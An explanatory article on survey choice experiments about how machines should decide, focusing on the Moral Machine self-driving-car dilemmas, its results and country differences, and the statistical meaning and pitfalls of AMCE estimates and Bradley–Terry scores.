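# Choice experiments on how the public wants AI systems to behave

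## What a choice experiment about machine behaviour is

A choice experiment is a survey in which people repeatedly choose between described options, so that researchers can infer what drives their choices. Economists, market researchers and political scientists have long used such surveys to study consumer goods, environmental policy and candidates for office. Over the past decade, researchers have also used them to learn how the public wants machines to make decisions that will help some people and harm others.

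In a typical question, from *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the brakes of a self-driving car fail as it nears a pedestrian crossing. If the car stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman, who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill its own three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. What should the self-driving car do? The respondent clicks on one of the two outcomes and goes on to the next accident. The experiment gathered about 40 million such choices through a website.

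A researcher can learn almost nothing from a single answer. Someone may spare the passengers because they are younger, the pedestrians broke the law, one passenger is a child, or a car ought to protect the people inside it. But if thousands of people answer, and the make-up of the two groups changes from question to question, the researcher can separate these reasons and estimate how much age counts when everything else varies, how much obeying the signal counts, and whether answers differ between countries. The larger hope is that these estimates can inform the rule the machine follows.

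### The trolley problem

The scenario of the car with failed brakes comes from a thought experiment in moral philosophy. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the question is whether a bystander should switch it to a side track, where it will kill one. Philippa Foot discussed a version in 1967 in which the driver chooses the track, and Judith Jarvis Thomson named it the trolley problem in 1976. In surveys, about nine in ten people say they would divert the trolley. Yet most people object to pushing a heavy man off a bridge to stop it, even though the same number would die, and there is a large literature on why.

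In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) give the modern version of the trolley problem, in which a car without brakes will run over five pedestrians unless it swerves into a barrier and kills its only passenger. Survey researchers mainly borrowed the trolley problem's format, a choice between two certain outcomes. Real crashes allow more than two manoeuvres, and their outcomes are uncertain. Awad and colleagues defend the simplification as ordinary practice in a controlled experiment, which holds everything constant except the features under study. A realistic crash would mix many causes together, and the answers would apply only to that crash. This defence is reasonable for finding out which features affect people's judgements, but it gives less reason to think the same judgements would hold if the car could also brake late and injure someone.

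### Why researchers ask instead of watching

The answers are evidence of stated preferences, which are preferences inferred from replies to hypothetical questions. Revealed preferences are inferred from real behaviour, as when an economist works out the value of a lake from what anglers spend on travelling to it. Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017) explain in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* that researchers need hypothetical questions when nobody has data on real choices, or when the change in question lies outside anything yet observed. They work mostly on the environment and health, where researchers had produced at least 7,500 stated preference studies by 2011.

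The method has always had opponents. Johnston and colleagues quote a 1965 remark: "Ask a hypothetical question and you will get a hypothetical response." Economists call the gap between hypothetical and real answers hypothetical bias, and they can sometimes measure it. In a well-known 1979 test, researchers asked goose hunters what price they would accept for their hunting permits, and also made real cash offers. The hypothetical prices were about 60% too high. But the amount hunters said they would pay for a permit roughly matched an estimate based on their travel costs, and many economists read the study as support for the method.

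The case for asking people is stronger for machines than for geese. A programmer has to write a self-driving car's instructions before a crash, and Awad and colleagues argued in 2018 that people must therefore agree on them beforehand, however rare such crashes are. Records of human driving are little help, because drivers who die cannot report whether they faced a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one. Awad and colleagues argued in their 2020 article that better records would not settle the matter either, because a driver acts on impulse in the last second before a collision, whereas a programmer has time to think. Researchers therefore need to find out what people consider right when they can reflect calmly.

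Respondents are judging what a car ought to do, so the complaint that they would act differently at the wheel does not apply. Researchers could check the hunters' hypothetical prices against real sales, but they can't check these judgements against anything respondents later do, except perhaps buying such a car or voting for a law about it. They mostly have to look for careless, confused or unstable answers inside the survey itself.

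### Attributes, levels and profiles

Suppose a researcher wants to know how people's choices depend on a pedestrian's age and on whether the pedestrian is crossing with or against the signal. Each feature that varies is an attribute, and its possible values are its levels. Here age has the levels young and old, and the signal has the levels with and against. A profile is one complete option, with one level for each attribute, such as an old pedestrian crossing with the signal. Two attributes with two levels each make four profiles.

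For each question, a computer chooses every attribute of two pedestrians at random, as if by tossing a coin, and shows the two profiles side by side. The respondent must say which pedestrian the car should spare. This is a forced choice because the respondent cannot declare a tie, refuse, or ask the car to treat both alike. Researchers call an experiment a conjoint experiment when its options combine several randomly varied attributes.

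If most of the old pedestrians in the survey were also crossing against the signal, nobody could tell whether respondents were reacting to age or to lawbreaking. The coin tosses prevent this by making young and old pedestrians obey the signal equally often, apart from chance, and giving them the same mix of opponents. Any difference in how often respondents spare them must then come from the word "young" or "old".

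Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) warn in *Conjoint Survey Experiments* that respondents may associate an attribute on the screen with one that the researcher left out. Someone who spares the young pedestrian may be thinking of the years that pedestrian has left to live, but the experiment would record this as a preference about age. Adding attributes reduces the problem but makes each question harder to answer. Bansak and colleagues also compare forced choices with ratings, in which respondents score each profile separately. A forced choice may make people think harder about what they are giving up, while ratings let them approve or reject both profiles. The conclusions can depend on which method a researcher uses.

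### From choices to numbers

Say that the small experiment is over, that each profile appeared equally often, and that the (invented) results are these:

| Profile | How often respondents spared it |
|---|---|
| Young, with the signal | 80% |
| Young, against the signal | 60% |
| Old, with the signal | 40% |
| Old, against the signal | 20% |

Respondents spared young pedestrians 70% of the time, the average of 80% and 60%, and old pedestrians 30% of the time. The difference, 40 percentage points, is the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of being young instead of old. An AMCE is the average change in the probability that a profile is chosen when one attribute changes level. The same calculation for the signal gives 60% minus 40%, or 20 points, so in this example age affected choices twice as much as obedience to the signal did.

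Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced the measure in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014) and explained it with an election. The effect of wealth in a single contest is the probability that voters choose a rich candidate over a particular opponent, minus the probability that they choose the same candidate over the same opponent when the candidate is poor but otherwise unchanged. The measure is the average of this difference across every combination of the candidate's other attributes and the opponent's attributes. Nobody can calculate this average directly, because the same voter cannot see the same contest for the first time twice, but random assignment allows a researcher to estimate it from ordinary survey data.

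The averaging makes large designs possible. Bansak and colleagues described imaginary candidates for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination by ten attributes, which yielded 233,280 possible profiles. Their 503 respondents saw 30 profiles each, or 15,090 in all. That was far too few to compare particular candidates with one another, but enough to show that describing a candidate as straight instead of gay raised the probability of being chosen by about 4 percentage points on average.

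An AMCE belongs to an attribute. A machine that has to rank whole cases needs a number for each case, and for this many researchers use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every option a score and makes the chance of choosing one option over another depend on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A's score is 1 point higher than B's, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so about 73 of 100 respondents should choose A. According to Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 and called the quantities he estimated "playing strengths". Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

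In practice researchers know the choices and use the formula to find the scores that fit them best. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* with three imaginary patients who need a kidney. Of 100 people asked about each pair, 63 prefer patient a to patient b, 72 prefer a to c, and 58 prefer b to c. In the form of the model given above, the best-fitting scores are 0 for a, about −0.56 for b and about −0.92 for c. Freedman and colleagues print the exponentials of these scores, 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which is an equivalent way of writing the model. The scores predict shares of 64%, 71% and 59%, each within about a point of the observed figure. They cannot match all three exactly because only two of the three gaps between scores can vary independently. The model is useful because it puts every option on one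 scale, so it can also predict choices between pairs that no respondent has compared.

### What people compare

Researchers can use the same statistics to study very different questions. In the car dilemmas, respondents compare two outcomes of one decision. The outcomes differ in personal features, such as the age, sex or status of the people at risk, and in structural features, such as the number of people and whether the car swerves or stays on course. A respondent may care only about the structural features and hold that the car should save the larger group, whoever is in it.

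Freedman and colleagues asked instead about people competing for a scarce good. Their respondents imagined giving a single kidney to one of two patients. One patient might be 30 years old, with one alcoholic drink per month before diagnosis and no other major health problems. The other might be 70, with five drinks per day and skin cancer in remission. Three attributes with two levels each make eight profiles and 28 possible pairs, and every respondent judged all 28. With one kidney and two patients, the scenario has hardly any structural features, so respondents can choose only by the patients' personal features. Their choices produce an order of priority among kinds of people, which an algorithm can apply repeatedly to a waiting list.

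Researchers can also ask people to compare whole systems with different properties. A respondent might see two programs for screening job applicants, one more accurate, the other easier for a rejected applicant to question. Each profile describes a decision-maker, much as Bansak and colleagues' profiles describe politicians. The answers can guide a government or company deciding which system to buy or permit. They do not show how the system should decide a particular case, just as a vote for a senator does not settle how the senator should vote on a particular bill.

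### From the question to the rule

Turning respondents' choices into a machine's behaviour involves six steps: the question, the permitted answers, the sample, the estimate, the combined rule and the use. The kidney study went through all six on a small scale, and the researchers had to make their own decision at each step.

To choose which attributes to test, Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which attributes of a patient a kidney policy morally ought to consider, and which it ought not to. Age came out far ahead, though they acknowledge that it probably benefited from being mentioned as an example in the instructions. In the experiment itself, respondents could only choose one of the two patients, so anyone who would have preferred to draw lots could not say so. Such restrictions can affect the results. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*,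 argue that the public's apparent wish for cars to value some lives above others is a product of the trolley format.

Freedman and colleagues recruited 289 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and note that such workers may not be representative of the general population. For the estimate, they fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the participants' 8,092 choices. This step also completed most of the aggregation, the combining of many people's preferences into one decision rule, because it used everybody's answers together to produce a single score for each kind of patient.

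The algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants that the available donors allow, and uses the scores only to choose between solutions that reach this number. Freedman and colleagues had never asked whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another, and they thought it inappropriate to let the scores decide that. They ran the algorithm on simulated patients and do not recommend their weights for a real exchange, which they think would need the judgement of patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. Awad and colleagues likewise do not believe that the Moral Machine answers are enough, on their own, to inform how anyone programs a self-driving car.

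## The Moral Machine: its dilemmas and its results

Awad and colleagues opened the Moral Machine website in English on 23 June 2016. Between November 2016 and March 2017 they added Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. They hoped the site would go viral, and it did. By 20 December 2017, the cut-off date for their 2018 article, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions. The site stayed open after that, and Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)* gives later totals of over four million users and 70 million dilemmas.

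Awad and colleagues needed so many people because they wanted to vary nine attributes at once and compare countries. A conventional survey can test whether people would rather save the young than the old. But nine attributes combine into millions of different accidents, and recruiting a representative sample in every country to judge them would have been close to impossible. So they turned the survey into a game. After 13 dilemmas, players saw which character they had spared most often, which they had sacrificed most often, and how their priorities compared with everyone else's. They could also share their results with friends.

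A drawback of this approach was that the sample included only people who had chosen to play. Players who disliked their summary might also have come back and answered differently. Awad and colleagues checked for this by analysing only each player's first completed session, and the nine effects kept the same direction and order.

### How the website built a dilemma

The website had 20 characters: a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man, an elderly woman, a large man, a large woman, a male and a female athlete, a male and a female executive, a male and a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each dilemma had two groups of one to five characters, and the player decided which group the car would kill.

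A session contained two dilemmas on each of six character dimensions and one that was entirely random. The dimensions differ enormously in how many match-ups they allow, as Awad and colleagues calculated:

| Dimension | Who faced whom | Distinct match-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Species | People against the same number of pets | 193,038 |
| Social status | Characters of higher perceived social value against characters of lower | 58,547 |
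| Gender | Female characters against their male counterparts | 791 |
| Age | Younger characters against older ones of the same sex | 461 |
| Fitness | Fitter characters against less fit ones of the same sex | 461 |
| Number | A group against an identical group with one to four extra characters | 1,168,629 |

The count for the age dilemmas, for example, comes from six pairings: boy and man, girl and woman, man and elderly man, woman and elderly woman, boy and elderly man, girl and elderly woman. The program picked one to five pairs, with repeats allowed, and put the younger member of each pair on one side and the older member on the other. A "young" group could therefore consist of ordinary adults if the group facing it was elderly. There are 6 ways to pick one pair, 21 to pick two, 56 to pick three, 126 to pick four and 252 to pick five, or 461 in all.

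For each match-up, the program also randomised three features of the situation. The first was which group would die if the car stayed on course (two possibilities). The second was whether both groups were on foot or one was in the car (three possibilities, since either group could be the passengers). The third was the pedestrian signal, which could be absent, make a group's crossing legal, or make it illegal (three possibilities). When both groups were on foot and there were signals, one group had a green light and the other a red one. Multiplying the 1,421,927 match-ups by 2 × 3 × 3 gives 25,594,686 dilemmas, reported in the article as "approximately 26 million".

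More than four-fifths of these possible dilemmas concern the number of characters, but players saw each kind equally often because every session included two of each. The random dilemma came from a much larger pool. It could set any group of up to five characters against any other, which allows more than 14 billion pairings before the program adds signals and passengers.

Awad and colleagues left all uncertainty out of the dilemmas. There was no doubt about who was a doctor and who was a criminal, and each choice was certain to kill one group and spare the other. They also left out any relationship between the player and the characters, so nobody had to choose between a stranger and a spouse.

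Players saw small drawings of the characters and could press a button to read a description of them. The effects were larger in answers from players who had read the description. Awad and colleagues infer that their published figures may be too low because some players misread the drawings. That is plausible, but players chose whether to press the button, and those who did may just have cared more about the details.

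### The nine effects

Awad and colleagues calculated an AMCE for each attribute. From the strongest effect to the weakest, players preferred to spare:

1. humans over pets
2. more characters over fewer
3. the young over the old
4. pedestrians crossing legally over those crossing illegally
5. people of higher status over people of lower status
6. the fit over the large
7. females over males
8. pedestrians over passengers
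9. whichever group the car would spare by staying on course

Awad and colleagues give exact values for two of the effects, 0.49 for sparing the young over the old and 0.06 for staying on course. In each age dilemma, players had to choose between a younger group and an older one, so 0.49 means they spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. By the same arithmetic, they let the car stay on course about 53% of the time. Players cared much more about who would die than about whether the car had to swerve to kill them.

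A figure of 53% could come from players who were nearly indifferent, or from one group who nearly always wanted the car to stay on course and a slightly smaller group who nearly always wanted it to swerve. Awad and colleagues point out that players could follow a simple rule, such as always driving straight on, and an average over everyone's answers cannot show how many did.

In the main analysis, "higher status" refers only to executives, compared with homeless people. The social-status dilemmas also included doctors, pregnant women and criminals, but Awad and colleagues removed these so that the effect would reflect that comparison. They write in a footnote that they neither endorse valuing some humans above others nor suggest that cars should discriminate on any of the grounds in the experiment.

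They also used the random dilemmas in which one character stood alone on one side to compare each character's chance of survival with that of an ordinary adult man or woman. The baby in the stroller gained most, followed by the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. Next came the doctors, athletes and executives, then the large characters, the homeless person and the elderly. The dog, the criminal and the cat came last, in that order, with the criminal only slightly below the dog.

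A lone girl's probability of survival was 0.15 higher than a lone adult's, and a cat's was 0.16 lower. These figures are on a different scale from the 0.49 age effect, which is the gap between two groups in the same dilemma, where sparing one group means sacrificing the other. The girl's figure compares her with an adult who faces the same random mix of opponents. Those opponents often outnumber the lone character, and much of the choice depends on who they are.

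### Differences between respondents

In October 2016 Awad and colleagues added an optional survey on age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, which 492,921 people completed. For each characteristic they compared two contrasting groups, such as men and women, the oldest and youngest quarters of respondents, or people earning more than $80,000 a year and people earning less than $10,000. That made 12 groups with nine effects each, and all 108 effects pointed in the same direction as the worldwide results. Men and women both favoured female characters, for example, though women did so more strongly.

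These characteristics overlap (for example, the women in the sample tended to be younger), so Awad and colleagues also ran regressions that included all six at once. They report that none had a sizable influence, but they single out two effects. Men were less inclined to spare females, by 0.06, and more religious people were more inclined to spare humans, by 0.09 for each standard deviation of religiosity. The article prints these figures as 0.06% and 0.09%, but the regressions predict a choice coded as 0 or 1, so they most likely mean 6 and 9 percentage points, which are modest but not negligible effects.

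Awad and colleagues conclude that individual variation matters for theory but is not essential information for policymakers. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that broad groups, such as men, conservatives or graduates, agree on average about which side to favour. Smaller groups, such as religious women over 60, might still differ, and every group contains people who chose the other way. If 75% of players spare the younger group, a policymaker who follows the majority overrules the other 25%.

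### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues worked out each player's country from their device's IP address. They kept the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and calculated the nine effects separately for each. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125.

"The Moral Machine Experiment" compares countries by converting each effect into a z-score, which is the country's value minus the average across countries, divided by the standard deviation. A country that scores 1 on sparing the young favours them one standard deviation more than the average country does. The distance between two countries is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their nine z-scores. The clustering algorithm starts with 130 clusters of one country each. At every step it merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters, until only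 one is left. These mergers form a tree with three large branches.

Awad and colleagues call the branches Western, Eastern and Southern. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and within it the Scandinavian and Commonwealth countries form separate groups. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, along with France, its overseas territories and some countries it once ruled.

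The Eastern countries showed a much weaker preference than the other clusters for sparing the young over the old and people of high status over those of low status. Both preferences were strongest in the Southern countries, which also favoured women and fit people the most and humans over pets the least. The Western countries were the most inclined to let the car stay on course. The clusters hardly differed in how much they favoured pedestrians over passengers or the lawful over the unlawful.

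The z-scores can make small differences look large. Across countries, the effect for humans over pets ranges from roughly 0.3 to 0.7, while the effect for staying on course ranges from about 0 to 0.09. Standardising gives the two effects equal weight, so countries can be far apart in the tree because of a preference that rarely changes what their people choose.

The clusters resemble familiar cultural regions. Awad and colleagues cut the tree into nine clusters and compared these with the nine regions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, a standard grouping of the world's cultures. About 59% of countries fell into a cluster where their own region was the most common one, far more than when the researchers assigned countries at random. There were still many exceptions, such as Brazil, which was grouped with Russia and Poland, and Vietnam and Tunisia, which were grouped with the United States and Britain.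 Language does not seem to explain the pattern, because the clusters were much the same when the researchers used only answers from people who had looked at the pictures without reading the description, although some of the countries with French links changed clusters.

Researchers have since used the country results for other purposes. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each country as a single voter whose moral weights come from a Bradley–Terry model of its people's answers. This simplification is convenient, but it hides all disagreement within a country. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses country scores from the project's website to judge robots run by language models, in dilemmas where nobody dies. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) tests language models on the original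 nine attributes.

The scores on the project's website are easy to misread. The website rescales each effect so that the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the country with the strongest gets 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* lists these values:

| Preference | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More characters over fewer | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
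| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher status over lower | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of 0.00 means that it came last among the 117 countries on the website, not that Japanese players were indifferent to how many people died. Before rescaling, even the lowest national effects for sparing more characters are around 0.4, so players in those countries chose the larger group about 70% of the time. A car that followed majority opinion in either Japan or the United States would save the larger group, other things being equal.

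### What goes with the differences between countries

Awad and colleagues then tested whether countries' preferences correlated with their other characteristics. They used rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put countries in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when the orders are reversed.

| Fact about the country | Preference | Correlation | Number of countries |
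|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing more characters | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Sparing the lawful | 0.30 | 122 |
| GDP per person | Sparing the lawful | 0.34 | 110 |
| Economic inequality | Sparing higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing females | 0.29 | 104 |
| Cultural distance from the US | Distance from the US in the nine effects | 0.49 | 72 |

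Awad and colleagues offer an explanation for most of these differences. They suggest that collectivist cultures teach respect for older members of the community, which makes people less willing to sacrifice the old for the young. In their account, people in countries with weak institutions are more forgiving of jaywalkers because they see others break rules without punishment. The differences in behaviour are not large. Awad and colleagues report that a rise of one standard deviation in the rule of law goes with a rise of 3.4 percentage points in sparing people who obey the signal.

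The correlations help check the data. If players had clicked at random or as a joke, their countries' results would not match measures that other researchers had collected for other purposes. Awad and colleagues use the correlations mainly to support data from a self-selected sample, and say they do not try to establish causes.

The correlation with inequality, for example, could arise in several ways. Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may reduce both income gaps and favouritism in the game. They also mention that well-off people are overrepresented among the players, especially in unequal countries. Players who spared executives may therefore partly have been sparing people like themselves, in which case the correlation would reflect who visited the website more than what people in the country think. A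 correlation between countries also need not hold among the individuals within them. In an unequal country, the players who favour executives may not be the ones who have experienced the most inequality.

Countries also share histories and cultures, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. If Norway and Sweden are both individualistic and both favour saving more lives, they may amount to one observation counted twice. To measure how much this matters, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated data for 236 countries in which two variables had no causal connection but each tended to be similar in neighbouring countries. When neighbours were strongly similar, ordinary regressions found a false relationship in up to 77% of the simulations, when the rate should have been 5%. When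 the strong similarity was instead between countries with a shared cultural ancestry, the rate was 36%.

Claessens and colleagues also reanalysed 12 published correlations between countries. After they controlled for geography and ancestry, half were compatible with no relationship. They did not examine the Moral Machine correlations, but they found that measures including individualism, GDP per person and inequality were similar in culturally related countries. Moral Machine preferences also vary by region, as the clusters show. The 2018 article treats each country as an independent observation, so its very small p-values are probably too small.

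*Neighbours and relatives* examines correlations between cultures more generally and likewise finds that similarity between neighbours can often explain relationships that researchers had read as causal. There is some disagreement about how to correct for this. *Non-Independence of Nations* warns against using one correction for every study, because the problem has several distinct sources and each may need a different one. Awad and colleagues controlled for geographic distance in one analysis and still found that countries culturally closer to the United States had preferences more similar to American ones. Cultural and geographic distance together explained about 18% of the variation among 65 countries.

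### What Awad and colleagues concluded

Awad and colleagues suggest that the three strongest preferences, for saving humans, more lives and young lives, could be "building blocks" for machine ethics, or at least subjects that policymakers should consider. They do not say that policymakers must adopt them, and they note that the preference for the young conflicts with Germany's official guidelines. They expect that a government that decides against giving children priority will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a self-driving car kills children in such a dilemma. The experiment gives some reason to expect objections, but it did not measure how strongly people would react to a real crash or whether a good explanation would satisfy them.

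"The Moral Machine experiment" ends by saying that the differences between countries, "while substantial, may not be fatal" to a shared machine ethics, but its supplement says that universal regulations will be hard to achieve. The data support both views. Most countries lean the same way on most attributes, which is enough for agreement on simple cases, such as a car that must hit either one adult or three. But they differ in how strongly they lean, and this matters when preferences conflict, as when saving two elderly people means killing one child.

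Awad and colleagues also say that policymakers should not treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences", because nobody can guarantee that the players represent their countries. They argue that the players probably resemble the people most interested in driverless cars and likely to buy them early. Pedestrians, however, will encounter these cars whether or not they are interested in them.

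The accepted manuscript contains several points that are missing from the printed article. Awad and colleagues write there that the preferences for sparing pedestrians and for staying on course seem too weak to matter much in policy debates, and that they hope governments will hold their own inclusive public consultations. They also expect that opinions may change once self-driving cars have killed people whose names the public knows, and they present their results as a baseline for measuring that change.

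## How choices are turned into preference weights, and what the weights mean

The Moral Machine's effect of 0.49 for age depends partly on how much the players care about youth and partly on how the website paired its characters. If the program had paired them differently, the same players with the same opinions would have produced about half that figure. This follows from how researchers define the average marginal component effect.

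### The definition

Take the effect of being young instead of old. Let Y be 1 if a respondent spares a pedestrian and 0 if not. Let a stand for the pedestrian's other attributes and b for the complete profile on the other side. In simplified notation, the definition that Hainmueller and colleagues give is

AMCE = Σ p(a, b) × [E Y(young, a, b) − E Y(old, a, b)]

E means the average over respondents, so E Y(young, a, b) is the share of people who would spare a young pedestrian with attributes a when the opponent is b. The bracket is the effect of youth for one combination of a and b, and p(a, b) is that combination's weight in the average.

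The weights matter whenever one attribute changes the effect of another. Suppose being young raises a pedestrian's chance of survival by 0.6 if they obey the signal but by 0.2 if they ignore it. If half the pedestrians in the survey obey the signal, the AMCE is 0.4. If nine in ten do, it is 0.56, although nobody's opinion has changed. Hainmueller and colleagues point out that researchers can choose the weights, for example to match how often the combinations occur in real life. Most researchers use the frequencies in their own experiment.

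Awad and colleagues had this problem because the website showed dilemmas without pedestrian signals more often than dilemmas with them. They gave extra weight to the rarer kinds because the website's frequencies "do not reflect distributions in reality". Weighting the kinds equally does not reflect reality either, but it at least makes clear what mix of dilemmas is being averaged.

Researchers run a linear regression of the choices on the attribute. When the attribute has two levels, this gives the same result as subtracting the share of profiles chosen at one level from the share chosen at the other. They adjust the margin of error because one person's answers tend to resemble each other, and because choosing one profile means rejecting the other.

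Many researchers also report the two shares, which they call marginal means. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 14,239 people, who each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. It reports marginal means in the main text and AMCEs in a supplement.

### What the estimate assumes

Hainmueller and colleagues show that this comparison of shares gives the right answer if earlier questions do not affect later answers, the order of the profiles within a question does not matter, and the researcher assigns attributes at random. Awad and colleagues checked each of these assumptions.

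To check whether earlier questions affected later answers, they calculated the nine effects separately for each position in a session, from the first dilemma to the thirteenth. The effects were very similar at every position and always pointed in the same direction.

To look for effects of order, Awad and colleagues compared outcomes on the left of the screen with outcomes on the right. (On phones, which show one outcome at a time, they compared the outcome shown by default with the other one.) The effects again nearly matched, but they would have done so even if players strongly favoured one side. Suppose players spare the young group 90% of the time when it is on the left and 60% when it is on the right. On the left, young groups then survive 90% of the time and old groups 40%. On the right, the figures are 60% and 10%, so the gap is 50 points on both sides. The gaps have to match, apart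 from small differences due to weighting, because a young group always faces an old one. Such a bias has little effect on the average, since the program chose the sides at random and the bias therefore helped young and old equally often.

Awad and colleagues controlled the random assignment. They confirmed that the kinds of dilemma had appeared about as often as the design intended, and that using the actual frequencies instead of the intended ones hardly changed the effects. But they had ruled out some combinations as unrealistic, such as passengers crossing against a signal. If they had compared all pedestrians with all passengers, only the pedestrians would have included lawbreakers, so the comparison would have mixed the effect of being a pedestrian with the effect of breaking the law. They therefore compared pedestrians with passengers only in dilemmas without signals, and measured the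 effect of obeying the signal only in dilemmas where both groups were on foot.

The assumptions about carryover and order apply to every respondent, but the checks compare only averages. If half the players became more inclined to spare the young during a session and the other half less inclined by the same amount, the average at each position would stay the same. The checks therefore support the average effects but don't show that any particular player answered consistently. Researchers can find that out only by asking people the same question again.

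Researchers also cannot estimate the effects for most individuals from the data. Someone who played a single session of the Moral Machine saw only two dilemmas designed to test age. Those two answers can contribute to an average over millions, but they are far too few to measure how much age matters to that player.

### How the pairing changes the number

Suppose someone always spares the young and picks at random when both pedestrians are the same age. If young pedestrians always face old ones, this person spares every young pedestrian and no old ones, so the effect is 1.

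If the program instead draws the two ages independently, half of the young pedestrians face an old one and always survive. The other half face another young pedestrian and survive half the time. Young pedestrians therefore survive 75% of the time. By the same reasoning, old pedestrians survive 25% of the time.

| | Young always faces old | Ages drawn independently |
|---|---|---|
| Young pedestrians spared | 100% | 75% |
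| Old pedestrians spared | 0% | 25% |
| AMCE of being young | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The person's preference is as strong as possible in both columns. With independent ages, half of the questions give no information about it, so the effect cannot exceed 0.5.

The Moral Machine used fixed pairs. Awad and colleagues later added a few dilemmas in which similar groups faced each other, such as two all-male groups, but left them out of the main results. They write in their supplement that including these dilemmas with equal weight would halve five of the nine effects (species, age, status, fitness and gender). The effects for staying on course, for pedestrians and for obeying the signal would grow, because players would more often face two groups that differed in nothing else. The effect for saving more characters would stay the same, since a larger group can only face a smaller one. They think these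 changes would make it unfair to compare the nine effects.

This affects the ranking of the nine effects, which is probably the experiment's most quoted result. The effect for humans over pets ranks first but is no higher than about 0.7 in any country, so halving it would leave at most about 0.35. The effect for more characters ranks second and is at least as large as the 0.49 for age, so it would move to first. Age would fall to about 0.25, and obeying the signal might overtake it.

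Fixed pairs suit the question of how often people would spare the young when a car must hit either a young person or an old one. Independent ages are better for measuring how much being young improves a pedestrian's chances against whoever is on the other side. The two kinds of number aren't directly comparable, because a study with independent ages could find an effect of 0.25 even if its respondents held exactly the same views as the Moral Machine's players.

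### An average effect is not a majority

The effect for the young can also be positive even when most people favour the old. Suppose five people judge accidents in which the age of each group and its size (large or small) vary independently. Three always save the larger group, and save the old when the groups are the same size. The other two always save the young.

The first three people ignore age in the half of the questions where the groups differ in size. In the other half, they always favour the old. Someone who favoured the old in every question would have an effect of 0.5 in that direction, so their overall effect is half of that, or 0.25.

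| Respondents | How they decide | Effect of being young, per person |
|---|---|---|
| Three | By size, then in favour of the old | −0.25 |
| Two | Always in favour of the young | +0.50 |

The average is (3 × −0.25 + 2 × 0.50) / 5 = +0.05. The experiment would show a slight preference for the young, even though three out of five people favour the old when other things are equal.

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that an average marginal component effect (AMCE) can point the opposite way from the majority's preference, even when every respondent has consistent preferences. An AMCE combines how many people lean each way with how much the attribute matters to them, so a minority with strong feelings can outweigh a majority with weak ones. In research on AI, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for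 error correction?* (2026) states that neither its AMCEs nor its marginal means are majority preferences.

Other political scientists accept the arithmetic but reply that an AMCE measures an attribute's effect on a candidate's expected vote share, which is what most election researchers want to know. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so the strength of a preference matters. Nearly all right-handed voters might favour a right-handed candidate if everything else were equal, but hardly anyone would vote on that basis. The AMCE of handedness would therefore be close to zero, even though a count of preferences would make it look decisive.

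Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, separates two uses of these experiments: measuring what respondents prefer and measuring what gets a profile selected. Both uses are reasonable, and which one matters depends on the question. A government that wants to know whether most people would have a car spare the young, other things being equal, needs a count of people, which an average marginal component effect (AMCE) does not provide.

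The Moral Machine's design reduces the problem. Its age dilemmas always had groups of equal size, so group size could not override age. Under this design, the five people above would produce an effect of −0.2, which correctly shows that most of them favour the old. But the signal, the passengers and the car's course still varied, and any of them could override a player's view about age.

Abramson and colleagues provide a method for calculating limits on the share of respondents who prefer a feature. In a rough version for the age effect with fixed pairs, the individual effect is at most 1 for a player who favours the young and at most 0 for one who favours the old. An average of 0.49 therefore requires at least 49% of players to favour the young, provided that each player counts equally and leans the same way in every situation. The true share could be much higher, even close to 100%, if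 many players favour the young but often choose based on the signal or something else. A clear majority probably favours the young, but the AMCE alone doesn't prove it.

### Average effects and weights in a model

AMCEs also do not show the rate at which people would trade one attribute for another. For example, a programmer could not divide one effect by another to find how many old people the public thinks a car should sacrifice to save one child. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* notes that its own effects share a scale, but that the differences between them are not trade-off rates.

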